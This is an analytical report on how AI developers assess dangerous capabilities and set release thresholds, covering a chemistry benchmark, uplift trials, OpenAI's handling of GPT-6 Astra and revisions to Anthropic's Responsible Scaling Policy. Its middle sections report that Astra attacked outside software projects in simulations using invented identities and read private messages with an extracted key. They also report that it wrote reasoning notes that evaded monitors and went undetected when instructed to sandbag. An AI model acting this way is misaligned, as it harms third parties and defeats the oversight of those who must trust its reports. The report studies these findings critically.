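In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with CAISSI. The questions are dual-use, meaning their answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

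DualChem measures knowledge and refusals but not uplift, because no novice tries to do anything with the answers. A score of 67 per cent could overstate how helpful a model is. If a procedure had ten steps and the model's advice on each were right 67 per cent of the time, all ten would be right in about 2 per cent of cases, assuming errors were independent and nobody corrected them. The score could also understate the model's help if a user needed advice on only one difficult step, or could try several answers and discard those that failed. The refusal results are ambiguous too, since a model that answers a dual-use question may be helping an ordinary chemist. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent leaks, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

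In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how dangerous its answers are. This can reveal problems that no fixed set of questions covers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, as saying that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

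Relman's account and the companies' reply could both be accurate. Red-teaming has no control group, so it can't show how much more a novice would gain from a model than from searching the internet. It may exaggerate the danger, because an expert asks better questions than a novice and can pick out the good answers. But experts may dismiss as common knowledge an answer that a beginner would find valuable, and a few specialists working for a few days may miss a jailbreak that thousands of users would eventually find.

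### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The models that Hong and colleagues tested were out of date when the results were published in February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They got access to GPT-5 only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 before the paper appeared. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the 1.4-fold estimate is at best a baseline for those models.

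Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment. But Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That is comparable to the cost of some leading question sets, so Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

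He proposes running trials about every six months and using cheaper tests for the releases in between. The trials would show how far the cheaper tests can be trusted. As he acknowledges, this plan works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a trial with worrying results, which rules out open-weight models. The plan also requires a stable relationship between question scores and laboratory success, and a single trial with so few successes can't establish one.

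### Deciding without a trial: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had to make such a decision in the trial's fourth week. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" capability level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. (Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds depend on similar judgements.) OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it said that it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice such help.

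The designation was precautionary, and OpenAI launched the product with stronger safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and automated monitoring of conversations about biology. Hindustan Times reports that results like those from the virology test influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. By mid-2025, models were outscoring the experts on such tests, so the results were no longer reassuring.

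The trial doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. Righetti says its result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but a possible 2.6-fold increase could still count as meaningful help. Waiting for the trial would have meant either delaying the product by seven months or launching it without the extra protection. Righetti also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because reliable classifiers take months to develop.

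## A release decided by a capability threshold: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's new model Astra was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company could not rule out a Critical level of capability, which none of its models had reached before. Within four weeks, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and released it with restrictions. A year earlier, it had had similar doubts about ChatGPT agent's capability in biology and had treated that model as High, a less dangerous level. OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the rules for such decisions.

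### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before each major release, OpenAI measures capabilities in three areas, which it calls tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria.

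Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Level | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
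| Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse and misconduct | Safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and a halt until it has specified what a Critical standard requires |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

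OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each model and compare the scores with indicative thresholds, set in advance, that suggest the model may have reached a capability level. They can add slower investigations by experts. A Capabilities Report collects the results, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. The CEO or designee also appoints the group's members and can decide without waiting for its recommendation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

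The group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no maximum probability, unlike the safety case objective of less than one chance in ten million a year. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimize" is vague enough to fit any dangerous level of capability. The framework lists claims that could justify a release, for example that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors catch those who do, or that only trustworthy people have access. But OpenAI chooses how to measure each claim and what result is good enough.

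OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### From doubt to release in 27 days

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It began to isolate its test environments, strengthen protection of the weights and monitor every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

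OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had breached the company Hugging Face in July, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The framework leaves open whether a model that might be Critical triggers the required halt and whether the new controls amount to a specified standard, so it is unclear whether OpenAI complied. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the designation on 1 September, describes Astra's safeguards but doesn't set out a general Critical standard to compare them with.

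By then OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, whereas its earlier designation had been a precaution. It also believed that its safeguards minimized the risk enough for release. Two days later, on 3 September, it began the rollout. According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), only selected organizations had access at first. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but blocked the creation of exploits.

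### The evidence for Critical

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the public test based on known flaws in Chrome. The test gives partial credit for each stage of an attack and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Allowing five attempts is reasonable because attackers can also try five times, but it makes a perfect score easier to reach.

OpenAI doubted the result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, describes a run in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and used it to complete the task. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, with much less computation, and that it found and used two previously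 unknown flaws. Astra couldn't have recalled those two flaws, so finding them is better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

However, all 20 flaws are in the same piece of software, and the first condition for Critical requires success against many systems. To judge that condition, OpenAI relied on expert assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into complete attacks. The browser attack escaped the isolated area meant to contain web pages, and the operating system attack gave an ordinary user full control.

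Two systems are still a small sample, and the outside evidence is mixed. Irregular found that Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", which neither OpenAI's framework nor its announcement defines. Astra's 11 complete runs on AISI's hardest range, reported in December, make the designation look more reasonable, although nobody was defending that network. Wrongly calling the model Critical would also be a safer mistake than wrongly withholding the designation, provided that the designation led to stronger safeguards.

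The biology results were less clear. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, after the model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. One of the three was a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which it does to avoid mistaking a refusal for ignorance. OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new. It set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged for each one that choosing a number was difficult. Astra reached none of the four thresholds. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement.

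### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate establishes

To protect against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs safety classifiers alongside the model, investigates suspicious accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers risky. In the best-known safeguard result, which covers only the refusal training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

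Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. The OpenAI system card says that other AI models, instructed to break earlier GPT models, wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But human attackers may try methods that neither attacking model would produce.

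The result also doesn't estimate how many attackers would fail, because an attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, eight prompts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. At Sol's rate, two prompts would give a 65 per cent chance. In practice the attempts are not independent. Astra might always refuse one family of prompts and always accept another, in which case one published prompt recipe could matter more than the average success rate. Astra also did better than earlier models on a harder test that OpenAI ran, in which an attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt.

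On the other hand, OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers and other production safeguards, which should stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. A user who tries eight jailbreaks in a row may also lose their account. The most useful number for the release decision would be the time a skilled person needs to get past all the layers together. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues measures this time, which can't be worked out from the refusal rate for one layer.

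OpenAI therefore kept the advanced functions from most users. A small group of testers got them first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems. In a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Astra's high scores on the ExploitBench tests reflect what it can do with Daybreak Blue access. Ordinary users should be able to do much less with it, as long as the safeguards hold.

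OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. Whenever Astra uses tools, for example to run commands or browse the web, classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop the task. In ChatGPT, the user may then be asked to approve the action, but for businesses using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, particularly long ones.

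### No attacks in OpenAI's test, many in AISI's

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a propensity evaluation to check whether Astra would do something similar. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden target, in the systems around each exercise. A model that couldn't solve the problem legitimately could attack the honeypot and steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at this in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately.

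In a different test, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise, and invented identities to win their developers' trust.

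AISI published its own report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September. It found such attacks more often in Astra than in OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The system card had given a lower figure on 3 September, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the test.

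| Test | What counts as a failure | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted target in the test equipment | 0% | 55.4% | OpenAI |
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing a command that an automatic reviewer has refused | 0% | 5% | OpenAI |
| Workplace warnings | Looking for a way around a barrier such as a denied login | 19% | 64% | OpenAI |
| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misconduct, as judged by an automatic monitor | 0.063% | 0.135% | OpenAI |
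| Simulated supply chain | Attacking outside software projects | 29.2% | 6.3% | The Next Web |

Both sets of results can be true because they concern different boundaries. OpenAI's honeypot was part of the test equipment, while AISI's forbidden targets were outsiders' projects. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots like this one, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. That training could teach a model to leave test equipment alone but not other people's software.

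Attacks also fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. In its reasoning, Astra often mentioned the task's limits before breaking them. It asked for permission in 81 per cent of cases, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Precise instructions could probably prevent most of this behaviour. But people often forget to forbid things that seem obviously wrong, and two attacks in 500 would still be too many for a company running thousands of tasks.

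It is harder to explain why Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's. One possible explanation is that Astra is more skilled. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a weaker model might attempt one and fail to complete it. Sol's low rate may therefore partly reflect a lack of ability, and Astra's higher rate may not mean it is more inclined to attack.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often raised this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulated world. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, AISI's result is much less worrying. But AISI notes that models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

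Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but argues that this does not show it will respect limits everywhere. The replayed coding tasks support this view. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' earlier work and had Astra and Sol each continue them. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the model extracted a password-like key from a running service and used it to read private messages. At this rate, Astra would receive about 630 such flags in a million similar tasks.

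OpenAI concedes in the system card that the absence of honeypot attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary published the same day, describes Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope and leaves out AISI's findings.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The summary does include another unwelcome result, a drop in monitorability from Sol to Astra. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers or acts. These notes are useful only if they reflect what the model is doing.

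Astra tends to write shorter notes that leave out the incriminating parts. It is also much better at following instructions on how to write them, doing so 61 per cent of the time in tests with notes of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16 per cent for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer. AISI found that, without writing any notes, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in the training data.

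This matters for capability thresholds because it makes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, harder to detect. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the notes caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement therefore depend partly on the assumption that it was trying. The finding that it is Critical in cybersecurity doesn't depend on that assumption, because it is based on what Astra succeeded in doing.

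In its defence, OpenAI says it got most of these results by instructing the model to evade monitors. It has not shown that Astra sandbags of its own accord. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the honeypot, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack. Monitoring therefore still seems to work well for conspicuous attacks, although an AISI case study published in November describes how the choice of attacks can make such tests misleading. Quiet underperformance is much harder to catch because it looks like a genuine mistake.

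OpenAI adds that it relies mainly on Astra's good behaviour, with monitoring as a second layer. But the evidence of good behaviour has a similar weakness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days for its tests, found that Astra's notes showed signs of recognising the test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misconduct it measured to be weak evidence. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra is much safer than Sol for everyday work but argues that these two traits make it hard to be confident about its deeper alignment.

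OpenAI says it will not let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. It has promised to explain its approach but did not give the limit in the system card.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the objection to self-grading

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that the company dropped the plan in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The decision was based on the model's conduct rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI had already shown with GPT-6 Astra that it would release a Critical model if it considered the safeguards sufficient.

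Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded the use of the version it had released. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", continuously running agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to the system card. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range. That test measures attack skill, so it doesn't show whether the newer version keeps to its scope any better.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. Critics can still object that OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, all while competing with other developers to release models. Under the framework, outside testing happens only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is also so vague that an outsider with every test result would still not know which result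 should have prevented the release.

OpenAI argues in the framework that it is accountable because employees can report violations, the board can reverse decisions, and the company publishes its results and reasons for each major release. OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI gave AISI, Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio access to Astra, and included AISI's unfavourable findings in the system card. It also announced the designation before the release, although this drew attention to the model's danger.

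These checks limit what OpenAI can claim more than what it can do. AISI produced the one result in the table that reversed OpenAI's ranking of the two models, but it had too little time to finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent, and it had no power to delay the release.

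## A threshold policy rewritten: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, originally included a pledge to halt that was similar to the one in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic replaced the pledge in February 2026. The policy was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

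### Safety levels and a pledge to stop

The original policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired a capability threshold with the safeguards needed above it. Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

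Anthropic activated level 3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards for users had four layers, which Anthropic had outlined in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026): access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring of suspicious conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. Because these safeguards were ready, activating level 3 caused no delay.

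On 14 May, Anthropic also loosened the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse would more likely come from many people sharing a jailbreak than from stolen weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard just as it first had to meet it. In March it had already dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

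### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The table gives the thresholds in version 3.4, of 8 July 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for the two chemical and biological thresholds.

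| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic training | Protections at least as strong as level 3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | The same protections, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
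| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: widely trusted systems could plausibly commit sabotage | Regular reports on capabilities, conduct and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research: AI replaces researchers or dramatically accelerates progress | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and better red-teaming | A strong argument covering attacks by states, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

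Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the ways a catastrophe could happen, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where Anthropic departed from safeguards it described earlier. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If their decision depends heavily on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

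Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the automated research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version and publish their assessment. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. However, version 3.4 guarantees a fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance.

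The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. One goal from February was for Anthropic to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a clear standard of comparison, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

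### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Unless it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must then delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

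In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

Neither duty applies if several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. The duties also do not apply to a model that has crossed only a chemical or biological threshold, because "highly capable" refers only to automated research.

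In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company. The two conditions are worded the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.0, but Anthropic has since changed the definition of the automated research threshold on which they depend.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge?

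Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it admitted that ruling out the automated research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to MarketNews's summary of its announcement, Anthropic also considered the requirements of the highest safety levels almost impossible for one company to meet alone.

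The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, made a similar charge in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model.

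The argument about rivals is reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and made the pledge anyway. By 2026 it was much closer to the point where the pledge might force it to stop. Less than nine months after the rewrite, it declared that it had met the automated research threshold. Meeting the comparable threshold in the old policy would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready or stop. The timing supports the critics, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A pause would also reduce some risks, such as sabotage by Anthropic's own models, whatever rivals did.

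Uncertain measurements are a weaker reason for the change. When Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, it added safeguards, which it could do because they already existed. At the highest levels, where it didn't expect to meet the requirements alone, the same caution would have meant stopping. The main obstacle was therefore the disadvantage of stopping while others continued, rather than the difficulty of measuring.

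GovAI gives the change a qualified defence, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This seems right, since a pledge that fails when needed gives false assurance. But the new policy gives outsiders much less to hold Anthropic to, so it depends more on the quality of the Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the first report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

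### The biological thresholds in use

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Anthropic therefore keeps its classifiers and other level 3 protections. CB-1 concerns people much like the novices in the laboratory trial, but that trial did not cover models this recent.

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version lowers the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19 but requires a more capable model. A team with, say, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs must be able to use it in place of a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people have. "CB-2 not reached" therefore means different things before and after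 the rewrite. A model that made an expert team much faster but couldn't replace the missing specialist might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

### What it means to double the pace of progress

A company can meet the automated research threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second route has three conditions:

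- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To count as a doubling, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest such progress it has seen over at least three generations of models.

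Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. A developer moving at double speed fits two such years of progress into one, so its effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year, not 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would probably have a smaller effect, because experiments also take computing time. For example, if half of a project's time goes on the researchers' work and half on waiting for experiments, making the researchers twice as fast would cut the project to three quarters of the time, a speed-up of 1.33. Making them 12 times as fast would give a speed-up of only about 1.8.

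The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR collected these ratings in informal polls and interviews during an 11-week investigation. They are weak evidence because people find such questions hard to answer accurately, as METR had pointed out when it criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report.

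Benchmark scores are more informative. Anthropic combines many of them into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a spread of likely values, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true rate has at least doubled. The index also covers only abilities that benchmarks can measure.

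METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for so long.

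The Opus 5.5 system card reported no sustained doubling that Anthropic could attribute to AI. It put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate alone did not rule out a doubling. Outsiders could not have settled the question from public models, because their scores also fit a steady rate with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

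### Why Claude's share of the research does not settle it

Anthropic also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This share measures who does the work rather than how fast capabilities improve. If all tasks took equally long and came one after another, completing 26 per cent of them instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. The share could also rise because Claude takes on easy tasks, or extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done.

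It could also understate Claude's effect, since Claude may greatly speed up work that a person leads. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant. The amount of work Claude leads is therefore not a reliable guide to whether progress has doubled.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and they might have given Claude too much credit, for example by mistaking a long record of its activity for leadership. They cannot often have mistaken human-led work for Claude's in February, or that month's share would have been higher. This offers some reassurance about the later figures, but only if Anthropic kept the same rater and standard, and if Claude's growing involvement did not make human-led projects harder to recognise.

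Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. Its policy already gives a reason to do so, since it warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind risk assessments, and it recommends very high standards of proof.

### The threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking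 that the threshold had not been crossed. A result this close would have counted as crossing the threshold under the precautionary rule that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4.

Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its planned public share offering. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that Anthropic had already crossed it.

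Benchmark trends reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so waiting for them could make the safeguards late. Forecasts can avoid this delay, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both concerns are legitimate, but readers still have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

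Meeting the threshold brings Anthropic's own plan into effect, including the logs of all critical development work, but doesn't clearly require a delay. The duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to get when companies keep their best models private. The duty also depends on a "highly capable" model, as does the compulsory outside review, whereas "dramatic acceleration" describes the company's rate of progress. Anthropic has declared the acceleration without naming a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear under the policy whether either requirement now applies.

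## Access switched off and restored: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's policy leaves most decisions to pause a model with the company itself. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a US government export-control order led it to switch both off for every customer. The public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

### One model in two forms

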